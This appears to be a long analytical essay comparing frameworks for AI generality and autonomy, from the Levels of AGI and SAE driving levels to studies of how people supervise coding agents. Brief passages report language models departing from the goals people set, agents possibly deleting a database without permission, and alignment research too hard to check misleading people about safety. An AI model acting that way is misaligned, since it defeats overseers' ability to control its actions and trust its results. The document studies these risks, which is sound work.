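Most safety research has no benchmark score to measure success. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that agents doing research that is hard to check could lead people to believe that a dangerous system is safe, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues accept this limit, and chose their problems partly because they could use benchmarks, rather than human opinion, to determine whether a method worked.

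### Which of Kriuk's conditions the agents meet

The table applies Kriuk's three conditions and the four criteria for "strong" adaptiveness. It combines the self-configuration criterion with the condition on reconfiguration, which is nearly the same:

| Condition or criterion | Do the agents meet it? |
|---|---|
| Competitive with a specialised baseline | Yes on some clearly scored tasks, but only up to a few thousand dollars on NanoGPT |
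| Same human-set hyperparameters for every task | Partly: one harness served all ten alignment failures, but people chose benchmarks and a model for each |
| Reconfigures itself using the properties of the task | Yes for the models it trains, hardly at all for the agent itself |
| Notices when conditions change | Untested: none of these experiments changed the conditions without warning |
| Leaves people only what methods cannot infer | Partly: agents choose the training method, but people still give advice and set limits |
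| Keeps earlier abilities | Yes within limits, because people built checks that reject harmful changes |

The second condition depends on whether a benchmark is part of the task or part of the system's configuration. Kriuk counts AlphaJet's aircraft specification as part of the task. By the same standard, the benchmarks that define "deception" are part of the task, so Chen and colleagues' agents come close to meeting the condition. A prompt that tells an agent which settings tend to cause crashes is part of the configuration, because it helps with the solution.

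How much an agent configures itself depends on whether the model it trains counts as part of the system. An agent on its own changes only its notes and the contents of its input. Together, the agent and the model configure themselves more thoroughly than nnU-Net, which uses fixed rules. On two of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues' agents even switched to a different type of training during a run when it started to give better results.

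Treating the two as one system is more useful for someone who wants a working model and doesn't care which part produced it. On that reading, "mostly narrow" no longer describes foundation models well in machine-learning work with a clear score, though it is still fair where someone must first decide what a good result would be. Kriuk's definition doesn't distinguish these cases, because it counts the settings people choose and treats the task as given.

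### Who configured the agent

A defender of Kriuk's claim can reply that people did the adapting earlier, when they trained the language model and built the harness that turned it into a researcher. The harness matters a good deal. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from their sycophancy experiment, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Removing the shared forum lowered it from 23.3% to 17.1%. Each of these results comes from a single run, but they suggest that part of the agents' success is due to the people who designed the system. Kriuk's λ rule, which counts designers' settings against a system, would include this work.

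Agents now do some of the work of training other models. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 correct ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of its safety training. In about 60 hours, the agent tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and raised the model's score on an automated audit of those failures to 65%. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. However, the agent could choose only the data, and people had chosen the failures and the audit.

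Accounts from Anthropic and OpenAI indicate that their agents do more than run experiments. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. OpenAI researchers sampled ideas from the development of GPT-6 Astra and credited them to people, but said that the company's coding agent helped produce important insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

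So the reply is weaker than it was for TabPFN, whose developers chose its settings themselves. Earlier agents set a growing share of each new generation's configuration, so a count of human-set hyperparameters would fall. The count would fall unevenly, because agents have taken over much more of the coding and experimenting than of the planning. In OpenAI's data up to August, high-level planning was only a minimal share of what agents produced, and people still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

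## Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI classifies a system by how well it performs and on how wide a range of tasks, so a coding agent's place in the framework does not depend on whether people or earlier agents configured it. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed the framework in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), which they have since revised. They first compared nine ways of defining AGI or something close to it, including the Turing test and Suleyman's artificial capable intelligence. In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a second framework, which describes a system by a profile of ten abilities instead of a single level.

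### Performance and generality

The framework is a matrix with two columns. The narrow column is for systems that do a clearly scoped task or set of tasks. The general column is for systems that handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The rows compare a system's performance with that of people:

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
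| 0: No AI | Not rated | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks online |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and Llama 2, as of 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
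| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet |

"Skilled adults" are adults who have the skill in question. A program that writes English is therefore compared with adults who are fluent and literate in English, which is a harder test than comparing it with the whole population.

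A general system gets the highest level it reaches on most tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that chatbots such as ChatGPT were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, which made them "Emerging AGI". This rating describes the chatbots of that time, and later models are much better at mathematics.

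Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI is the level closest to most earlier definitions of AGI. Emerging AGI, despite its name, isn't general AI in the usual sense.

### How many tasks count as "most"

The paper doesn't specify which tasks to test or what share of them a system must pass. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks, and a system is at each of Levels 1 to 5 on two of them:

| Level | Tasks at this level or higher |
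|---|---|
| 1: Emerging | 10 |
| 2: Competent | 8 |
| 3: Expert | 6 |
| 4: Exceptional | 4 |
| 5: Superhuman | 2 |

This system is an Expert AGI if "most" means more than half, a Competent AGI if it means three-quarters, and only an Emerging AGI if it means 90%. Morris and colleagues write that passing the majority of a benchmark is enough for practical purposes, but they expect the eventual requirement to be a very high percentage. They doubt it will be 100%, because people are generally intelligent without being good at everything.

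The list of tasks matters as much as the threshold. If the testers split one of the system's Level 5 tasks into five, the system would look better without having changed. Morris and colleagues recommend a benchmark that testers keep extending with new tasks, including open-ended ones that people would have to judge, but they don't propose a specific one.

One way to avoid choosing tasks is to include all of them. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, refer to the Legg-Hutter score, which covers every task that a computer could simulate:

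score = sum over all tasks of 2^(−K) × performance on the task

Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. A task whose shortest program is 10 bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. The score is useful in theory, but nobody can calculate it because no procedure can find K for every task. For practical purposes, Genewein and colleagues return to the median person's performance on "most" cognitive tasks and cite the Competent AGI level, so the problem of choosing tasks remains.

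The human baseline is also unsettled, since people can do more with better tools. Genewein and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at anything by building one and asking it for the answer. They therefore define superintelligence by comparison with large groups of experts using the technology of 2010. Morris and colleagues suggest that the right tools depend on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for example, they would compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the realistic alternative.

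### Why human tuning doesn't count

Morris and colleagues set out six principles for defining AGI, and the first is to judge capabilities, not processes. They agree with Alan Turing that what a machine can do is a separate question from whether it can think, and they add that capabilities are easier to measure and more important for predicting a system's effects. There is no agreed test for consciousness, for instance, and today's neural networks perform well without learning as people do.

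Under this principle, the amount of human work behind a result is irrelevant. Kriuk's criterion, by contrast, depends on how many settings people have to choose. For example, the chess programs Stockfish and AlphaZero are both in the Superhuman Narrow cell of the matrix because they play better than any person. But Stockfish relies on a search that people specialised for chess, whereas AlphaZero learned three games with almost the same settings. In Kriuk's product formula, Stockfish would score 0 as the hand-tuned baseline, and AlphaZero would score close to 1.

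The two criteria can also rank systems in opposite orders. Suppose specialists tune one program separately for each hospital's scans, and it outlines tumours better than 99% of radiologists. A second program configures itself, reaches 95% of the first one's accuracy and does better than 90% of radiologists. On the Levels of AGI, the first ranks higher because it is Exceptional and the second is Expert. In Kriuk's formula, the first is the baseline and scores 0, while the second scores 0.95.

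Both rankings are valid. A patient would want the more accurate program, but a hospital without specialists to tune it might be better off with the less accurate one.

The conflict is smaller in the general column, because a general system must be able to learn new skills. Morris and colleagues argue that nobody can optimise a system in advance for every possible use. They also want tests of whether a system can recognise when to ask for help and judge what other people know or want. A system that engineers had to retune for every new task would do badly on a benchmark full of unfamiliar tasks. Self-configuration therefore raises a system's rating only when it improves performance.

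Human effort can also affect a system's results. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw. But they note that it may be only Competent in practice, since many users couldn't write prompts that produced its best images, and skilled prompt writers sold their prompts online. The framework rates a system's potential, so DALL-E 2 keeps its Expert rating even if a typical user needs a lot of help.

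Some researchers reject the focus on capabilities. In Musser's September 2026 Scientific American article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the AI researcher Joscha Bach argues that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to consume the entire internet and would learn much better than people from far less reading. This is a reasonable standard for learning efficiency, but it would exclude a system that did every job well but needed a huge amount of training data, which would be a mistake for someone trying to predict AI's effects on work.

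### Where the systems of 2026 belong

Genewein and colleagues, including Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe, who also co-wrote the original paper, provide the closest thing to an updated placement by the framework's creators. They write that current models are already superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough" to be AGI. By AGI they mean Competent AGI, so this leaves the models at Emerging.

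In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd reached the same conclusion in early 2026, when the newest models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Todd considered them expert at coding tasks of several hours and at mathematical and scientific questions with known answers, but worse than almost everyone at managing projects longer than a couple of days, dealing with people trying to cheat them, and learning from long experience. METR's time horizons indicate that models have since improved at longer projects, at least in software.

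The argument resumed when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. It lists OpenAI's own results for the model, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work.

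These figures show how uneven the model's performance is, but they can't determine its level, because they are benchmark scores and assigning a level requires human percentiles. A score of 57.9% could be far above or well below the median skilled adult's, depending on how people do on the same tasks.

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* classifies GPT-6 Astra as "competent AGI" using its own four-stage scale. In the first stage, a system works effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. For "competent AGI", Morris and colleagues require a system to perform at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, which is a much higher bar.

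Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president quoted by Musser, dates the arrival of AGI to the first language models, since people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Morris and colleagues answer that generality also requires a minimum level of performance. A model that attempts every kind of mathematics and often gets it wrong is general in a fairly weak sense. The disagreement is mostly about where to apply the label "AGI", because the Emerging AGI level describes the systems Agüera y Arcas has in mind.

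Emerging is the best-supported level for the models of late 2026, and it fits the shortfall that Epoch AI found in office work. But the label has become uninformative, because it covers both the ChatGPT of 2023 and models that can do a week of programming. A single level also doesn't show which tasks a model is good at. Morris and colleagues recognised this in 2023 and recommended that developers publish the mixture of levels for each model. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes profiles and metrics of this unevenness.

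### A separate table for autonomy

The matrix doesn't include operational autonomy. Morris and colleagues describe it in a second table, which covers how people and AI divide the work:

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example | Capability likely to be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | Sketching on paper | None |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates small parts of it | Using a grammar checker | Competent Narrow AI |
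| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work when a person asks for it | Summarising documents | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | A person and AI work as equals | Training with a chess program | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | AI leads, and a person gives guidance or does parts of the task | Using AI for scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | AI works on its own | A fully autonomous personal assistant | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

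"Expert" in this table is a role, and it doesn't mean the same as Expert performance in the matrix.

Morris and colleagues claim that greater capability "unlocks" higher autonomy but does not require it. Even when cars can drive themselves anywhere, for example, learners will still need cars without automation for lessons and driving tests, and some people will drive for pleasure. A company could use the same language model as a consultant for legal advice and as an agent for sorting email. A system's performance level therefore stays the same across these uses, but its autonomy level can change.

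This sound distinction separates two questions that people often confuse, what a system can do and how much to let it do alone. It also makes risk easier to describe. The table lists over-trust as a risk at the consultant level, and misaligned goals and concentration of power among the risks at the agent level.

The predictions in the last column have been less accurate. Chen and colleagues' alignment research agents chose their own methods, while people supplied the goals and the checks. That resembles autonomy level 4, which the table associates with Expert AGI. Genewein and colleagues' description puts current models two levels below that. Morris and colleagues partly anticipated this mismatch, since they expected uneven systems to allow higher autonomy on tasks that suit their strengths. If so, performance on the specific task is the useful predictor of autonomy, and the overall AGI level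 adds little to the prediction.

### Ten faculties instead of one level

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, fill in some of what the levels left open. They divide general intelligence into ten "cognitive faculties", drawing on research in psychology and neuroscience:

| Faculty | One of the abilities it includes |
|---|---|
| Perception | Counting the objects in a picture |
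| Generation | Producing speech, code or computer commands |
| Attention | Ignoring distractions |
| Learning | Picking up a skill by watching someone else |
| Memory | Remembering to do something when a cue appears |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions |
| Metacognition | Monitoring one's own thinking |
| Executive functions | Planning |
| Problem solving | Finding solutions in a specific field |
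| Social cognition | Responding appropriately in social situations |

The first eight are basic building blocks, and the last two combine several of them. As in the earlier framework, only what a system accomplishes counts, not how. But generation on this list includes controlling a body or robot, while the Levels of AGI exclude physical tasks.

Testing has three stages:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have seen the answers in training, and an independent party should check them. They should vary in format and in how hard people find them.
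2. Give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions and tools.
3. Work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms on each faculty, and plot the ten results as a profile.

Burnell and colleagues propose comparing AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, whereas the earlier framework used "skilled adults". Suppose 5% of the sample can program, and a system programs better than all the non-programmers and 30% of the programmers. It outperforms 95% + (0.30 × 5%) = 96.5% of the sample. By the earlier standard, it is at the 30th percentile, which is below Competent. A system could therefore be above the sample's median on all ten faculties and still fall short of Competent AGI by the earlier standard.

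The new rule for combining results is also stricter in that a score below the median on even one faculty counts as a significant weakness. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with such a score to struggle with at least some real-world tasks. Under the "most tasks" rule, strong results elsewhere could hide the same weakness. However, they acknowledge that researchers still need to show how each faculty affects practical work. Someone deploying a system would also have to test it on the actual job and measure its speed, which the ten faculties don't cover.

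The percentiles are approximate. A generative model can give very different answers to the same question, so a system might outperform 60% of people in one run and 45% in the next. A test of one faculty may also depend on another. For example, if a memory test uses long written questions, a low score could result from poor reading. Burnell and colleagues therefore want testers to report the uncertainty of every score.

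The paper's three example profiles describe hypothetical systems because several faculties lack good tests. In *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), Google DeepMind announced a $200,000 contest to design tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entries closed in April, and the company planned to announce the winners on 1 June.

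### Whether tools and harness belong to the system

Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools. Developers often don't disclose how their products work, so an outside tester may be unable to separate the model from the software around it. Testing the model alone would also provide little information about the product people use.

The drawback is that a system's measured intelligence then depends partly on its harness. Burnell and colleagues compare this to concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 test with a standard harness and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

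Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the web during a history quiz, the quiz tests its searching instead of its memory. Giving the human participants web access makes the comparison fair, but the quiz still doesn't measure memory. Burnell and colleagues conclude that testers will have to decide separately for each test which tools to allow.

Testing the whole system is awkward for a classification based on human specification, because engineers who write a better harness raise the system's score, and the profile counts their work as the machine's ability. Private tasks limit this somewhat, since engineers can't tailor a harness to questions they haven't seen, but they can still write one for a general type of question, such as puzzles on a grid.

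### An average score for AGI

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely tested account of human intelligence that arranges mental abilities in a hierarchy. One version of the theory has 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory abilities, including touch, smell and bodily movement.

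They derive ten abilities from the rest: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each contributes up to 10 percentage points to a total score, and 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. Todd notes that GPT-5 was close to the human level in knowledge, reading, writing and mathematics, but far below it in speed, memory, vision and hearing.

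Those are still the only scores on the project's website. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, also relies on the 2025 figures. The scores are well out of date as a description of current AI, but they distinguish GPT-4 from GPT-5, which are both rated Emerging under the Levels of AGI.

The main objection is to averaging the scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, gives the example of a system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on storing long-term memories. Its speed adds 9 points to the total, although a system that retains nothing new between sessions is hardly a general intelligence. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) similarly objects that an average lets excellence in one ability hide the complete absence of another.

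The criticism applies to totals below 100%, since a system can reach 100% only by having every ability in full. Choosing a replacement for the average is harder. If nine abilities are at 100% and one is at 0%, the average is 90% and the geometric mean is 0%. Improving the weak ability to 10% raises the average to 91% and the geometric mean to 79%. The average barely reflects a serious gap, while the geometric mean exaggerates the first small step towards closing it. A profile avoids both problems by reporting each ability's score separately.

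*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, considers the fixed list of abilities a strength, because nobody can drop an inconvenient ability after seeing a system's results. It also points out that the definition doesn't state whether a system may rely on a person's prompts. This gap matters for human specification because, if testers can write a careful prompt for each ability, some of the score reflects their work.

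### Placing the four systems

Only AlphaZero has a definite place in the matrix:

| System | Place in the matrix | Autonomy level in typical use |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Superhuman Narrow AI | 3, as a training partner |
| TabPFN | Narrow AI, from Competent to Superhuman | 1 or 2 |
| Driverless taxi | Narrow AI, probably Exceptional or Superhuman | 4 or 5 |
| Coding agent | Emerging AGI | 2 to 4 |

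AlphaZero would remain narrow even if one network could play all three of its games, because three board games are still a clearly scoped set of tasks.

TabPFN's level depends on which tools the people it is compared with may use. Nobody could match it by reading a table of 10,000 rows, so it is Superhuman compared with people working unaided. Data scientists with tuned software sometimes beat it, which suggests that it is Competent or Expert compared with them.

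Morris and colleagues expect that a car able to drive itself anywhere would be Exceptional or Superhuman Narrow AI. A self-driving taxi that stays within a service area has an easier task, but it could perform that task at the same level. The usual evidence compares the taxi's crash rate with the average for human drivers, which doesn't give its percentile among them. Suppose 90 of 100 drivers have one crash each over some distance and the other 10 have 11 each. The average is two crashes, so a taxi with 1.5 crashes over the same distance beats the average by 25% but does worse than 90 of the drivers.

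The taxi is also a counterexample to the autonomy table, which associates level 5 with Exceptional AGI or superintelligence. A narrow system can work alone if its task is defined well enough.

The coding agent is Emerging AGI because its general level depends on how well it performs most cognitive tasks, not just programming. It could be Competent or Expert Narrow AI if judged on programming alone. The 2023 matrix similarly listed chatbots twice, as Emerging AGI and, for short essays and simple coding, as Competent Narrow AI. The agent's autonomy level depends on whether its user approves every code change or leaves it to work overnight.

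## Levels of human supervision for vehicles and AI agents

Google DeepMind's autonomy table is one of several scales that rank systems by how people and machines divide the work. Some of the others cover machines such as cars, and some cover AI agents. The scales mainly measure operational autonomy and leave out most of what people decided before the system started running.

### The SAE driving levels

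The best-known scale is for cars. SAE International, an engineering association, defines six levels in its standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The levels differ mainly in who handles a failure and under what conditions the system may operate. A failure can be a broken sensor or any situation that the system can't deal with. The standard calls the response to a failure the "fallback" and the permitted conditions the "operational design domain", which can specify places, speeds, weather and times of day.

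| Level | Who drives | Who handles a failure | Permitted conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Not applicable |
| 1 | Person, while the system controls either steering or speed | Person | Limited |
| 2 | System controls steering and speed, while a person watches the road | Person | Limited |
| 3 | System | Person, when the system requests it | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | Limited |
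| 5 | System | System | Wherever a person could drive |

If fog closes in on a motorway, a Level 3 car prompts the person in the driving seat to take over, and that person has to be ready to do so. A Level 4 car has to reach safety, for example by pulling over, even if nobody responds.

At both Level 4 and Level 5, the vehicle handles failures without needing a person to take over. ANSI (2018), the American standards institute, explains that the two levels differ only in the conditions under which the vehicle may drive itself, which are unlimited at Level 5. The scale therefore mixes operational autonomy with generality. For example, car A drives itself around one car park, car B drives itself on every road in the country except in snow, and car C can also handle snow. None of them needs a person to take over. Cars A and B are at Level 4 and car C is at Level 5, even though the step from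 A to B adds far more generality than the step from B to C.

Using the full standard avoids some of this confusion. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* points out that the levels describe features, not vehicles, and that a description should give both a feature's level and its operating domain. One car could have a Level 3 feature for motorway traffic jams and a Level 4 feature for parking. Level and domain form a matrix, but people usually quote only the level.

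### A driverless taxi that requests advice

Waymo's taxis are at Level 4 because they operate without a driver inside set service areas. The company had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Also in October 2026, it announced nearly 250 square miles of new coverage in five areas, including Los Angeles and Nashville (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The new coverage increased the taxis' generality without changing their level.

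The taxis also get help from people. Waymo described the process in a letter of February 2026, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published:

1. The car meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request, but continues to drive.
2. The request goes to an available agent with the right training.
3. The agent answers within seconds, for example by checking whether the car is empty or suggesting a path around an obstacle.
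4. The driving system uses the advice or rejects it, and the agent moves on to a request from another car.

Waymo says its human agents never drive the cars and don't watch them continuously. The closest thing to remote driving is a tool that can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, and nobody had used it outside training by February. Tesla's remote operators can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour.

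Staffing figures support Waymo's claim. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time, for 3,000 vehicles and more than 400,000 rides a week. That amounts to about 11,760 hours of agent time a week, or at most 106 seconds per ride, which is far too little to drive the cars remotely. But each request takes only seconds, so the agents could still answer several per ride.

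*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all seven companies questioned refused to disclose how often people help their self-driving cars. The report argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. Waymo replies that the number of requests isn't a useful measure because the driving system resolves the vast majority of them before a human agent answers. This is a fair objection to counting requests, but it doesn't apply to the share of requests in which human input changed what the car was going to do, which Markey also asked for and Waymo didn't provide.

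Advice can also cause errors. In Austin, a Waymo taxi stopped behind a school bus, received help from an operator in Michigan, and then passed the bus while its stop arms were still out, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Markey's report describes what appears to be the same case and cites federal investigators' finding that the operator had given incorrect information. The car could have rejected the advice but didn't. In November 2026, regulators began investigating 2,895 Waymo vehicles because taxis kept passing stopped school buses after a software update meant to prevent it.

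The SAE level is a poor measure of how much human help a driverless car gets. A taxi that needed advice every mile and one that never needed any would both be at Level 4, provided the system did the driving and handled its own failures.

### The ISO scale and systems that change their own goals

ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard on AI terminology, has a similar scale for AI systems in general. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, summarise its six degrees of automation and quote its definition of autonomy, which the standard places above them:

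| Degree | Division of work |
|---|---|
| No automation | An operator controls everything |
| Assistance | The system helps an operator |
| Partial automation | The system performs some functions, and an operator stays in control |
| Conditional automation | The system does a specific job for a sustained period, and an operator is ready to take over |
| High automation | The system performs parts of its mission without outside intervention |
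| Full automation | The system performs its entire mission without outside intervention |
| Autonomy | The system can change its goal or intended domain of use without outside control or oversight |

Most of the ISO names resemble SAE's, but "full automation" in the SAE standard requires a car to drive wherever a person could, while in the ISO standard it depends on how much of the mission the system does alone, however small the mission. A taxi that never needed help within one city would be at SAE Level 4 but could count as fully automated on the ISO scale.

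The top degree also requires "autonomy" in a much narrower sense than most writers use. Running for years without supervision would not be enough. A driverless taxi would reach this degree only if it could decide by itself to deliver parcels instead of passengers, or to start working in another city.

Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, prefer a three-level scale from 1990 with a similar highest level. At the lowest level, a system achieves objectives that people set. At the next level it also adapts to changes in its environment, and at the highest it develops its own objectives. They argue that a six-level vehicle scale omits this last ability, and that no AI should have it without responsible human oversight. They cite experiments in which language models departed from the goals people gave them. Such departures are a reason for concern, but they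 don't show that a system can reliably choose and pursue its own goals.

A category for systems that choose their goals is useful because the SAE levels don't include one. But choosing goals isn't simply a further step beyond full automation. For example, a research agent might propose its own projects and wait for a person to approve each one. It would have more freedom over its goals than a factory robot that works unattended on the same job for a decade, but less operational autonomy.

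Gipiškis and colleagues rate capability on a separate scale from supervision. A system's capability level depends on whether it is transparent, always gives the same output for the same input, learns during operation, changes its connections to its environment with help from others, and can modify or copy itself. A system that is both opaque and unpredictable, as most language-model agents are, fits none of the levels as written, because every level for unpredictable systems also requires transparency.

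### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the role of the user. Suppose a shop wants an agent to move its customer records from an old database to a new one:

| Level and user's role | What the user does | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Operator | Plans the move and requests each piece of work | Writes a script to convert the dates when the user asks for one |
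| 2: Collaborator | Agrees a plan with the agent, moves the order history and corrects the agent's scripts | Moves the addresses and comments on the user's work |
| 3: Consultant | Answers questions, such as whether to keep customers who haven't ordered for ten years | Plans and carries out the move, asking for advice and preferences |
| 4: Approver | Approves the deletion of the old database | Makes the other decisions, including which customers to keep |
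| 5: Observer | Reads the log and can stop the agent | Does everything, including the deletion |

The most important change comes between Levels 2 and 3, when the agent takes the lead. At Level 3 the user still influences how the agent does the work, while at Level 4 the user mostly accepts or refuses particular actions. "Consultant" refers to the person here, but to the AI in Google DeepMind's table.

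Like Morris and colleagues, Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a choice separate from capability. They suggest that an outside body could issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may run.

The roles describe how people are meant to supervise an agent, but people may not act that way. An approver who accepts every request without reading it has little more influence than an observer. To classify an agent by the supervision it actually receives, a tester would need records of what users do as well as a description of the product.

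### Scoring autonomy from an agent's code

Running an agent to find out how independently it acts can be expensive and risky. For example, an agent being tested on whether it would delete a database without permission may delete a real one. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes scoring the agent's orchestration code, the part of the harness that connects the model to its tools and to people. The scores cover impact (what the agent can do, and where) and oversight (how people can monitor and control it).

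They demonstrated the method on applications built with AutoGen, Microsoft's software for creating agents. AutoGen shows why code can be informative. One of its settings determines whether the agent requests human input after every message, only when it is about to finish, or never. Another determines whether the code that the agent writes runs in an isolated container or directly on the user's computer. An agent for the shop's database might have these combinations:

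| Human input | Where the code runs | Impact | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every message | Isolated container with a copy of the records | Low | High |
| Never | Isolated container with a copy of the records | Low | Low |
| After every message | Directly on the shop's computer | High | High |
| Never | Directly on the shop's computer | High | Low |

The agent in the last row has the most autonomy by this method. Keeping the two attributes separate helps because the second and third agents need different precautions. The second can work alone fairly safely, but the third's safety depends on how well a person checks its messages.

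Code inspection is easy enough to apply to many agents before anyone uses them, but it measures what the software permits rather than what happens in use. If a developer replaces a weak model with a much stronger one and leaves the code alone, the score stays the same, although the new agent may work for hours where the old one got stuck after a minute. Inspecting the code also can't establish whether the person who receives the agent's requests reads them.

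### How people supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides some of the missing evidence about behaviour. The company analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code, its coding agent, and from its public API, which other companies use to build agents on Anthropic's models. It could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but in the API data it could see only individual tool calls, such as running a program or sending a message.

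For Claude Code, Anthropic measured the length of each "turn", which runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. It also recorded how often users turned on automatic approval for all actions, and how often they interrupted:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median turn | About 45 seconds |
| Turn length exceeded by one turn in 1,000 | Under 25 minutes in late September 2025, over 45 minutes in early January 2026 |
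| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% for users with under 50 sessions, over 40% by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% for users with around 10 sessions, about 9% for experienced users |

Most use was therefore brief, and the growth occurred only in a tiny share of turns. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when the number of users was growing quickly.

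Experienced users approved actions automatically more often, but they also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic's explanation is that they stop checking each step in advance and watch the work instead, intervening when something goes wrong. This is plausible, since someone who approves every action has little need to interrupt. But experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and people who disliked the agent's independence may have stopped using it before they became experienced.

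The agent also limited its own independence by pausing to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It paused most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of pauses), while 11% of pauses were requests for approval. When the agent paused, users acted more often as consultants than as approvers, in Feng and colleagues' terms.

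On the public API, 73% of tool calls appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was lower for complex goals (67%) than for minimally complex ones (87%), partly because approving every step of a long job is impractical.

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than users give them. Part of its evidence is that METR puts Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at nearly five hours, while even the longest turns in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures aren't directly comparable. METR's figure measures how long tasks take humans, so an agent that did five hours of human work in 42 minutes would already be using its full horizon. Stronger evidence is that turn length rose smoothly instead of jumping when new models came out, which suggests that it also depended on users' habits and the product,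 not only on the model.

The study covers one company's models, and Claude did much of the classification. When Anthropic checked a sample by hand, it found that Claude had sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper limit. The study could also have missed some human involvement, because a customer might review an agent's work later, outside Anthropic's view. The results describe late 2025 and early 2026, and coding agents change quickly.

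### Newer figures

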